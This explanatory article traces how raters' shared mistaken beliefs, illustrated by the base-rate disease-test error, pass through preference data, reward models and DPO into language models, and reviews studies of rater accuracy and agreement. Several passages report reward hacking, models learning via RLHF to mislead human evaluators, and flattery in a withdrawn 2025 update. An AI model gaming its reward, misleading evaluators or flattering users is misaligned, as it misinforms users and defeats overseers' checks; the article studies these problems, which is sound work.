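# How human raters' mistaken beliefs reach reward models and trained language models

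## How a rater's choice becomes a model's answer

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. They then train it to answer questions helpfully, a stage called post-training. Much of post-training has relied on raters, people who read two answers to the same question and record which they think is better. The best-known method for using these choices to change the model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits qualities such as tone and clarity, where what raters like is close to what the developer wants. Questions with a right answer are harder, because raters can be wrong about the answer. If many of them are wrong in the same direction, training can carry their mistake into the model.

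### The disease-test question

A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If someone with no known symptoms tests positive, what is the chance that they have the disease?

Many people say 95%. The right answer is about 2%, and a head count shows why. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and all 100 test positive. The other 99,900 are healthy, but 5% of them, or 4,995 people, test positive as well. That makes 5,095 positive results, and only 100 of them belong to people who are ill. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

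P(ill, given a positive test) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 1.96%

The 95% figure is the chance that a healthy person tests negative. Reading it as the chance that a positive result is correct ignores how rare the disease is. Healthy people so outnumber sick people that they account for nearly all the positive results.

Doctors make this mistake too. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, report that when Casscells and colleagues asked physicians the question in 1978, only 18% gave the correct answer of 2%, while 45% answered 95%. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014), in *Medicine’s Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, asked it again of 61 physicians, other hospital staff and medical students. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reported that 14 answered correctly, including 6 of the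 25 attending physicians, and that the most common answer was still 95%. Patients often overestimate their risk of disease for similar reasons, according to *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*.

Both surveys left out the share of sick people the test detects. The version above assumes it detects every case, which gives the highest answer the other numbers allow. If the test missed some cases, the answer would be below 1.96%. Wording also strongly affects how many people answer correctly. Johnson and Tubau note that when Cosmides and Tooby restated the problem as counts of people and said that the test catches every case, 72% of their participants got it right. So the error is not a fixed feature of human reasoning, but a rater sees the question in whatever form the user typed it.

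Suppose a user types the question in percentages and a language model produces two answers. One reads smoothly and says the test is wrong only 5% of the time, so a positive result means a 95% chance of illness and the person should see a doctor soon. The other gives about 2% and explains the false positives. A rater who believes the right figure is 95% finds the 2% answer absurd, perhaps even dangerous, and picks the 95% answer. The rater read both answers carefully and gave an honest but mistaken opinion.

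### From the choice to the trained model

The developer keeps a preference comparison, which consists of the prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that the chosen answer is often "not a globally correct answer". The rater only judged it better than the alternative shown. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training, which makes a confident choice indistinguishable from a guess.

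From there the choice travels as follows.

1. The base policy, meaning the language model as it stands before this training, writes two answers to the disease-test question. → One says 95%, the other 2%.
2. A rater picks the 95% answer. → The developer stores a preference comparison in which 95% beat 2%.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict choices like this one across a large set of comparisons. → Answers of the kind that raters picked get higher scores.
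4. The language model writes fresh answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores each one. → An answer of 95% scores well, an answer of 2% badly.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. → The model says 95% more often.
6. A user asks about a positive test. → The reply is 95%.

Raters take part only in step 2. Paying them to judge every answer the model writes during training would be too expensive, so the reward model stands in for them, including on answers no rater has seen. It gives each answer a single number, which a standard statistical formula derives from the wins and losses. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists what that number has to compress: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and culture and even the interface. There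 is no separate score for truth, so the 95% answer's score goes up whether it won because of the 95% figure or because it sounded confident.

The disease test is a hypothetical example here, and one mistaken comparison would have almost no effect on a reward model trained on thousands. The mistake becomes a problem when many raters make it. Nearly half of the 1978 physicians gave the same wrong number, rather than spreading their errors evenly between 0 and 100%. A reward model that accurately predicted such raters' choices would have to score that answer higher.

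Some developers skip step 3 and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert names Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 as models whose developers used DPO. *RubricHub* (2026) groups DPO with RLHF because both rely on human-labelled comparisons. DPO does not prevent the error in the disease-test example, because a comparison that favours 95% still pushes the language model towards 95%.

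### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards that discussions of RLHF often treat as one. Distinguishing them is central to much of the dispute over mistaken ratings. R* is what the developer actually wants, which on a technical question is correctness. R^human is the verdict of raters, who typically work individually and under time limits. R^train is the cheap automatic substitute for those verdicts, usually a reward model.

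| Reward | What it measures | The 95% answer | The 2% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | Actual correctness | Wrong | Right |
| R^human | The verdict of the rater in the example | Better | Worse |
| R^train | The learned imitation of such verdicts | High score | Low score |

Only R^train acts on the language model during training. R* is an ideal that researchers approximate with automatic tests or with experts who have no time limit. They treat the resulting verdict, called the gold label, as correct, but it can be wrong.

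Errors can arise between any two of these. A reward model may imitate its raters badly, and the language model may then drift towards answers that score well but that any rater would reject. This is the familiar form of reward hacking, in which the training score rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure. Wen and colleagues consider it the less harmful kind, since people who recognise bad output can reject it. In the disease test, the reward model imitates the raters faithfully but the raters are wrong, so an inspector who shares their belief will also approve the output.

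The same paper measures the difference in an experiment with programming problems. R* required a program to pass all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. R^human came from students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues built R^train by hand. In a pilot study, the students had mostly written a couple of simple tests per program, so R^train accepted any program that passed the two simplest benchmark tests for its problem.

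This crude substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with whether the code was actually correct. The substitute therefore matched the students' approval more closely than their approval matched working code. Like a well-made reward model, it imitates fallible judges well, so a model trained on it is rewarded for what students would approve.

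### Where human judgement enters now

The six steps above are the textbook version, but developers now combine several kinds of reward in one training run, and few publish the details. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly direct account of how one company does it. OpenAI fine-tuned its models on ideal responses from humans or existing models, then ran reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals. These covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written guidelines for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The weights can matter as much as the choice of signals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it came to believe that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began to withdraw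 the update three days after release.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often grade answers by comparing them with a known solution or by running tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains models on those grades. Lambert explains that developers can also use these checks to build comparisons without a rater, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. If someone had entered the correct answer of 1.96%, an automatic checker would reject the 95% answer every time, whatever raters believed. But developers rarely want only correctness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that verification leaves open what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much.

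Open-ended answers lack such checks. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that there is no ground truth to verify against, human ratings are expensive, and learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. One response is to replace the rater with a judge model, a language model that marks answers. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a model's verdict less than a cent. Another response is to give the judge model a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Developers also combine methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions worked better together than either did alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) takes recent technical reports, including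 DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as a sign that large developers find rubric-guided and program-based rewards useful in practice.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this still depends on raters. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown. He also reports that leading companies treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they still use them. People are still needed for benchmarks and ground-truth labels, and they write prompts and work on the hardest tasks. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but more biased. The disease test fits that rule badly, because the physicians' errors leaned in one direction and averaging over more physicians would not have removed that bias.

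Some of the research that Lambert reviews recommends sending most comparisons to a judge model and the challenging ones to people. That makes sense if the people know the subject, but if they don't, it concentrates human ratings on the questions where raters are most likely to be wrong.

Most medical questions also aren't exam problems with numerical answers. A user who writes that a screening test came back positive and asks how worried to be wants an explanation, and explanations have no answer key. The mistaken 95% can appear in a kind and well-organised reply, where a rater or a judge model has to notice it.

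## When a rating is mistaken, and when it is only noisy or a matter of taste

A rating is mistaken when the developer's question has a right answer that doesn't depend on who judges it, and the rater records a different one. For example, a rater who picks the 95% answer to the disease-test question is wrong if the developer asked which answer is correct, but may be right if the developer asked which is kinder.

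Under this definition, whether a rating is mistaken doesn't depend on the rater's honesty or effort. A careful physician who believes the 95% figure gives a mistaken rating, while a rater who picks 2% by tossing a coin gives a correct one, though the method is unreliable. When the task asks only which answer is better overall, a rater may know that 2% is right and still choose the 95% reply for its gentler tone, without holding any false belief.

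### Five reasons for a rating

| Why the rater chose the answer | Example | Is the rating mistaken? | Do more raters help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The rater thinks a positive test means a 95% chance of illness | Yes | No, if most raters share the belief |
| No belief, so the rater follows a cue | The rater knows nothing about drug doses and picks the more confident answer | Yes, if the confident answer is wrong | No, if most raters follow the same cue |
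| Missing information | The rater cannot open a contract and picks a summary that omits a key clause | Yes, if the other summary is more accurate | Only if some of them can read the contract |
| Random slip | The rater knows the answer but clicks the wrong button | Yes | Yes |
| Preference for a style | Both answers give 2%, and the rater likes the one with a table | No | They show which style is more popular |

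A rater who lacks information may still reason well from what they can see. This was partly true of the students who checked programs on a couple of simple test cases. Some researchers model this case separately, because a developer who knew what the rater could see might be able to correct for the missing information.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use a method from survey research to separate some of these causes. They treat a label as the truth plus three kinds of error:

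label = truth + difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the rater + momentary slip

A further formula converts the sum, a value on a hidden scale, into the probability of a correct label. In a hypothetical example of a stable tendency, two raters each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. The rater with medical knowledge marks the claim true both times, and the other marks it false both times. In a hypothetical example of a slip, a rater marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true once and false the next time.

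Averaging over many raters reduces the effect of their slips, and also of their stable tendencies if those lean in different directions. It doesn't remove the effect of an item's difficulty, which influences every rater's label. The disease test is an example, since its wording leads many people to the same wrong number.

Measuring these errors requires deciding what the truth is. Chew and colleagues tried two ways, using a dataset in which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences. Two months later, the same raters reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The first method counted any departure from the consensus as an error, and the second counted a label as an error if the rater who gave it later rejected it. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error under the first method but lower odds under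 the second. Part of the first result is due to how ambiguity was measured, which was from the raters' own labelling patterns. Neither method would detect the disease-test mistake if most raters believed the 95% figure, because the consensus would be 95% and a rater who looked again would probably stand by it.

### When the right answer depends on context

A tomato is a fruit in botany, because it grows from a flower and holds the seeds, but it is a vegetable in cooking. Suppose a user asks which vegetables to roast, a model includes tomatoes, and a rater marks the answer as false because tomatoes are fruits. The rater's botany is correct, but the rating is mistaken because the user was asking about cooking. The same objection would be right in a biology quiz.

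Sometimes it isn't clear from the prompt which sense of a word the user meant. If someone types only "Is a tomato a fruit?", a good answer gives both the botanical and the culinary sense. A rater who has to choose between a purely botanical answer and a purely culinary one is choosing an interpretation, not making a factual error. Chew and colleagues add a separate term to their formula for such differences, so that a rater's stable reading of a question doesn't count as noise.

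Context doesn't make every answer correct, however. For the disease-test question as stated, 95% is wrong. But a rater might assume that a doctor ordered the test because the patient had symptoms. That rater is answering a different question, in which the starting chance of illness is higher than 1 in 1,000 and 2% is too low.

Developers try to settle such matters with written guidelines, but these can make "true" harder to interpret. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the instructions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, which told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that raters could take this as asking them to apply company policy, their own views or their community's standards. A small change in wording also changes the task. If the developer asks whether an answer is true given what the rater knows,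 a rater who believes the 95% figure can honestly say yes. That reply accurately reports the rater's belief, but it is mistaken as a rating of whether the answer is true.

In practice, a rater following guidelines uses "true" to mean roughly "correct as far as I can tell, in the sense the user seems to intend, unless the guidelines specify otherwise." The rater's judgment of the facts, their reading of the user's intent, and the guidelines can each be wrong independently. For example, a rater might follow the guidelines perfectly and approve an outdated drug dose because the guidelines contain it.

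### Why more raters do not cure a shared error

Suppose five raters judge an answer independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.7, this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, so the majority is right 84% of the time, more often than a single rater. If p is 0.4, it comes to 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317, so the majority is right 32% of the time, less often than a single rater. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, adding voters makes the majority more accurate when each voter is more likely than not to be right, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong.

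Real questions vary in difficulty, so an average accuracy can hide questions that raters usually get wrong. If raters are right 90% of the time on six questions in ten, and 40% of the time on the other four, their average is still 70%, but voting improves it very little.

| Raters per question | 70% accuracy on every question | 40% accuracy on every question | 90% on six questions in ten, 40% on the rest |
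|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 72% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 66% |

In the last column, 25 raters do worse than one. With an unlimited number of raters, the figure would fall to 60%, because the majority would be right on all the easier questions and wrong on all the harder ones. A developer who knows only that the raters average 70% can't tell whether the first or the last column of percentages applies.

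Majority voting would have made the physicians of 1978 less accurate. If those who answered neither 2% nor 95% had been made to choose between the two and had guessed at random, about 37% of the group would have picked the right answer, 2%. The majority answer among five such physicians would have been right about 26% of the time.

Raters can also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material may change what raters prefer. They call such a change a rater state shift if it lasts. In their model, if 20% of ratings come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for that kind of answer rises by 3 percentage points. Hiring more raters under the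 same conditions does not reduce this shift.

A shift that moves the raters' average in one direction is separate from correlation between raters, which makes the average less certain. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. Their average is as precise as the average of about 48 independent raters.

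All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they have no data from raters. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They expect strained raters to favour immediate emotional validation, which concerns tone more than facts. Fatigue could plausibly produce shared factual errors as well, if tired raters all stopped checking, but their paper doesn't test that.

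### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a genuine preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research for an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out, and from a measurement artefact, such as a response from someone who misunderstood the task.

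Ghafouri and colleagues take their clearest example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people score model replies. One rater saw the message "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only ratings that were already inconsistent, and they depend on how the researchers read each case.

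They then used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. To see whether inconsistency affects group verdicts, the researchers measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to their variation on random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

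This result shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts were better. The measure compares a rater's scores on different prompts, so it favours people who give every prompt in a theme similar scores, even when the prompts differ in severity. The ratings concern harm, where there may be no single right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

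Consistency is an even weaker guide on factual questions. A rater who firmly believes the 95% figure will give it every time and pass a repeat test. Changing the wording might reveal more, since the disease-test problem is easier when stated in counts than in percentages. That also suggests that some of the people who answer 95% had no settled belief and worked the figure out from the wording. This blurs the line between a false belief and a constructed response, although the rating is equally mistaken in both cases.

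Asking raters to explain their choices may not reliably sort these cases. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. The study recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each participant picked the better AI answer in each of 20 pairs. After ten of the pairs, a new page displayed an answer and asked the participant to justify choosing it. Six of these pages showed the answer the participant had chosen, but four secretly showed the rejected one under a heading that described it as the participant's choice.

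Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%). One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it called Lucifer a planet and never explained the name.

"Unreported" is a safer description of the undetected swaps than "unnoticed", because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had chosen. Criticising the answer didn't count. Language models coded the responses. In 34.5% of the swap trials, the justification matched the participant's original choice, so some memory of it had survived. In 21% it matched the substituted answer, which is the strongest evidence that people were defending a choice they hadn't made. Most of the other justifications were too vague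 to match either answer.

The swap also came after the participant had chosen. Although Wu went on to train reward models on deliberately reversed labels, the human experiment doesn't show that any original choice was wrong. It does show that a rater's later explanation can be a poor guide to why they chose an answer, so a developer can't rely on explanations to find the raters who follow cues. A simpler figure from the same experiment is better evidence of unstable ratings. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, where coin tosses would have matched about half, though some of that disagreement may be a matter of taste.

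### Who may say that a rating is wrong

A developer who overrules a rater needs a justification. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what raters are for, and each has different implications for the disease-test rating.

| Account | The rater's task | When is picking the 95% answer a mistake? | Who may overrule the rater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Judge as the system's designers would | When the designers would have picked 2% | The designers, freely |
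| Evidence | Provide independent evidence about a fact | Always, because the figure is wrong | Anyone with better evidence |
| Authority | Help decide, as one of a representative group | Never on factual grounds alone | Nobody, merely for disagreeing |

On the extension account, raters apply the designers' own beliefs and preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidate raters partly by how often the candidates agreed with them. This works well for tone. On a technical question, though, if the designers believed the 95% figure, a rater who picked 2% would count as mistaken. Coyne's framework also allows for designers who simply want their raters to track the facts. Those designers should choose raters for their knowledge and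 give their own opinions no special weight.

On the evidence account, a rating gives the designers a reason to change their minds. Coyne recommends this account for factual accuracy, using medication doses as the example, and says the developer should prefer raters with relevant expertise. A gold label is only further evidence on this account, and a rater who contradicts it may be right. The account also depends on raters judging independently. Coyne notes that in a 2022 project Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, but also discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat channel. Such discussion can correct misunderstandings, but can also spread one person's error to the other raters.

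In a second version of the evidence account, raters provide evidence of what their community believes or prefers. Picking the 95% answer could then be an accurate sign that most people find it convincing. If a developer collects ratings for this purpose and then treats them as evidence about medicine, the mistake is the developer's, even if every rater did the job properly.

The authority account gives a representative group of raters a say because of who they are, much as a legislature has one. Coyne applies it to whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Whether the model should answer is partly a question of democratic legitimacy, and a vote can settle it, but a vote can't change who won. Likewise, a representative group could reasonably decide how strongly a model should urge people to see a doctor after a positive test, but it couldn't make the 95% figure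 true.

Of the three accounts, only the evidence account directly makes correctness the standard for technical answers. But a single overall comparison mixes correctness with qualities that the other accounts handle better. Coyne recommends rating each quality separately, with its own raters and instructions. For the disease test, people who know statistics would check the figure, and others would judge whether the reply was clear and kind. Coyne leaves open how much each rating should count when training combines them into one reward.

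## How often raters get technical answers wrong

Whether extra raters help depends on how often each is right, so a developer needs to know how often people err on a given subject. Researchers have mostly measured this with volunteers and paid participants, not with raters hired to train a model. The error rates they found vary widely, partly because of the subject and partly because of conditions such as how long people had, what they could look up and who set the gold label.

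### Science questions that a web search does not settle

Rein and colleagues published GPQA in 2024 as a science test that people could not pass by searching the web. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-choice questions, and the writer's answer serves as the gold label. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight.

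These people had to pick one answer out of four, whereas a rater usually compares two. A rough conversion assumes that people either know the answer or guess evenly:

share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

accuracy between a right and a wrong answer = share known + (1 − share known) / 2

| Who answered | Score with four options | Share known | Estimated accuracy with two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
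| Non-experts with web access | 34% | 12% | 56% |
| Experts | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| Experts, after the correction | 74% | 65% | 83% |

On this estimate, a non-expert who searches for half an hour is right only slightly more than half the time. The real figure could be higher, because a rater also reads each answer's explanation and may learn from it. It could be lower than 50% if the wrong answer is more persuasive.

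When GPQA came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the hardest questions. By spring 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reached about 94%, according to the developers' own results collected in There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*.

The human figures, including the experts' 65%, are for the full set of 448 questions, although Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* attaches them to Diamond. A question entered Diamond only if both experts who checked it had answered correctly and most of the non-experts had not. Those experts therefore have a perfect score on Diamond by construction, so that 94% doesn't show that models beat specialists on it.

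The comparison with non-experts is much clearer. Most non-experts got each Diamond question wrong, so adding votes from similar people would probably not help much on those questions, which make up 44% of the full set. A non-expert rating a current model's answers to these questions would usually be less reliable than the model.

### Programming answers

Programmers can run code, which should make mistakes easier to find. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, using questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, two unlabelled answers to each question: the website's accepted answer and one from the free version of ChatGPT.

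Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly two minutes per answer. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they could not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

The raters failed to identify 39% of the wrong answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the 56 comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Choosing at random would have given about 63%, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. The 77% is also based on only about 20 choices.

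The same numbers give a rough estimate of how often participants preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer when shown one, which is closer to a rater's job. They chose a wrong ChatGPT answer over the accepted human one in about 27% of all comparisons (0.35 × 0.77). If they reached all eight questions equally often, ChatGPT was wrong in about 63% of comparisons, so they chose its wrong answers about 43% of the time (0.27 / 0.63). Some may have chosen a wrong answer for its clarity while doubting its accuracy, although 10 of the 12 participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

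Kabir and colleagues set the gold labels themselves by checking 517 ChatGPT answers against the accepted answers, official documentation and other online sources, spending about 25 minutes on each. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained any factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error, so some errors that participants missed may have been minor.

By that standard, 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The answers came from GPT-3.5, the 2023 model behind the free version, so the rate doesn't show how often current models err. The 39% miss rate depends on the readers as well as the model, and it may not have fallen since. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

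Half of the participants said they missed errors because they lacked expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but with 12 participants they would probably have detected only a strong one.

### Medical advice judged by lay people

Two studies that asked members of the public to judge medical answers got very different results. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. Participants saw either a doctor's reply or one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and said whether it was valid. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) used 15 short chatbot conversations, written by an AI tool, about five common problems such as heartburn and chest pain. The advice was accurate in ten and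 inaccurate in five. In August 2025, participants said how far they agreed that each piece of advice was accurate.

| | Shekar and colleagues | Denecke and Gabarron |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 96 people recruited online | 115 people recruited online |
| How they judged | Survey with ten answers each, yes or no | Survey with 15 conversations each, seven-point scale |
| Who set the gold label | Four physicians | The two researchers, without a clinician |
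| Accurate AI answers that participants approved | 95% | 75% |
| Inaccurate AI answers that participants approved | 87% | 23% |
| Chance that an approved answer is accurate, if half of all answers are | 52% | 77% |

The last row applies Bayes' rule, as in the disease test. In the first study, the chance that an approved answer was accurate was 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.87), or 52%. Approval was almost worthless as evidence, since one would assume 50% without asking anybody. In the second study, approval was informative. A developer who knew only that participants approved most accurate answers could not have told these situations apart, because the difference lies in how often participants approved wrong answers (the false positive rate).

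Several features of the studies may explain the gap. Shekar and colleagues' "low accuracy" group included doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones. An answer was included if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so the 87% does not measure only how often people accepted false claims. Shekar and colleagues also asked about less familiar matters, such as whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, while Denecke and Gabarron chose problems that most people would recognise. Each of their participants also saw three conversations about the same problem, which may have made the bad advice stand out.

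Even among those familiar problems, the false positive rate varied. 11% of participants accepted the inaccurate advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision. In one conversation about a child with a high fever, the advice was accurate, but 30% also disagreed that it was. Participants who rated their own health literacy highly did not differ significantly from the others in how much they trusted the advice.

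Both sets of gold labels have weaknesses. Denecke and Gabarron judged accuracy against standard medical knowledge and had no clinician check their labels. Shekar and colleagues used physicians, but those physicians may have been biased against AI. In a follow-up, three of the four original physicians rated AI answers significantly less accurate than doctors' answers when they knew which were which. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, gave the two groups of answers accuracy ratings that did not differ significantly. Some answers may therefore have been labeled low-accuracy partly because a model wrote them.

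Participants approved 81% of the doctors' replies, a slightly lower share than for the low-accuracy AI answers, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also found the doctors' replies harder to understand.

### Doctors and probabilities

Physicians know far more medicine than the public, but this does not reliably help them with the disease-test question. Its gold label comes from a calculation, so their wrong answers are errors rather than differences of medical opinion. Greenspun (2015), in *medicines uncomfortable relationship with math*, quotes the count from the 2014 survey, in which 27 of the 61 respondents (44%) gave the wrong answer of 95%, almost the same share as in 1978 (45%).

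Seniority made little difference in 2014. According to figures in Science News, medical students scored 20%, attending physicians 24% and other staff 23%. However, the groups were small and came from a single hospital.

The later paper *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* tested physicians and a control group of students on several Bayesian diagnostic problems. Practising physicians did not outscore the students overall, despite what the title suggests. On the hardest problem, which concerned a Covid-19 test, only 7% of participants answered correctly, and none of the resident physicians did.

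Physicians also overestimate how likely a disease is before they see any test results. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* asked 414 family physicians in Istanbul to estimate the chance that patients in written cases had various diseases. The median estimate for breast cancer was 10%, while the evidence supported 0.2%. The median was 5% for both cervical and colorectal cancer, while the evidence supported 0.01% and 0.06%, respectively. The estimates were too high in every case, so the error is systematic.

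The wording of a question can also change the direction of the error. Johnson and Tubau note that people given some versions of such problems just repeat how common the disease is. On the disease-test question, that would mean answering 0.1%, which is too low. Raters may lean towards 95% on one version of a prompt and 0.1% on another.

All these physicians had to produce a number rather than choose between two written answers. Some who would answer 95% unaided might recognise the correct reasoning if they read it. The surveys show how common the false belief is, but not how many physicians would still choose the wrong answer after reading both.

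### Why agreement is not accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires a gold label, which is expensive. Measuring agreement is much cheaper, since a developer only has to give two raters the same comparison and see whether they choose the same answer. Agreement rates are weak evidence of data quality for technical questions, though papers on RLHF often report them as a sign of it.

Suppose two raters independently judge which of two answers is correct, and each is right with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

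P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

| Raters | How often each is right | How often two of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and well informed | 90% | 82% |
| Independent and less informed | 70% | 58% |
| Independent and usually misled | 30% | 58% |
| All hold the same false belief | 0% | 100% |

The formula gives 58% agreement whether raters are right 70% of the time or wrong 70% of the time, and the least accurate raters in the table have the highest agreement.

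If we picked two of the 1978 physicians at random, the chance that both had given the correct answer, 2%, would be 0.18², or about 3%. The chance that both had given the wrong answer of 95% would be 0.45², or about 20%. If two physicians agreed on one of these answers, they would therefore be wrong about 86% of the time.

How often two raters agree sets limits on their average accuracy. When they disagree about which of two answers is correct, exactly one of them is right, and when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they agree on a share A of comparisons, their average accuracy is therefore between (1 − A)/2 and (1 + A)/2. For example, 75% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 12.5% to 87.5%. Low agreement rules out high average accuracy, but raters who agree often may still be wrong about most comparisons.

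Low agreement may also reflect differences in taste. Wu's participants matched the existing labels on only 56% of pairs, but many pairs had no single right answer. That rate would limit the average accuracy of labels and participants to 78% only if every pair had one correct and one incorrect answer.

Statisticians often report kappa instead, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

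κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kabir and colleagues used a version of it on their own labels. When two of them first labelled the same 20 ChatGPT answers, kappa was 0.45. They discussed their disagreements, merged overlapping categories and rewrote unclear definitions, and kappa reached 0.83 on 20 new answers. They then split the remaining answers between them, so for most answers the gold label came from only one person.

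The rise in kappa shows that the two labellers had come to apply the same definitions, which is necessary for their labels to be usable. But kappa would also have risen if both had misread a programming library's documentation in the same way, so the rise doesn't show that they were right about the code. Their evidence that the labels were correct was the checking itself, which took 25 minutes per answer.

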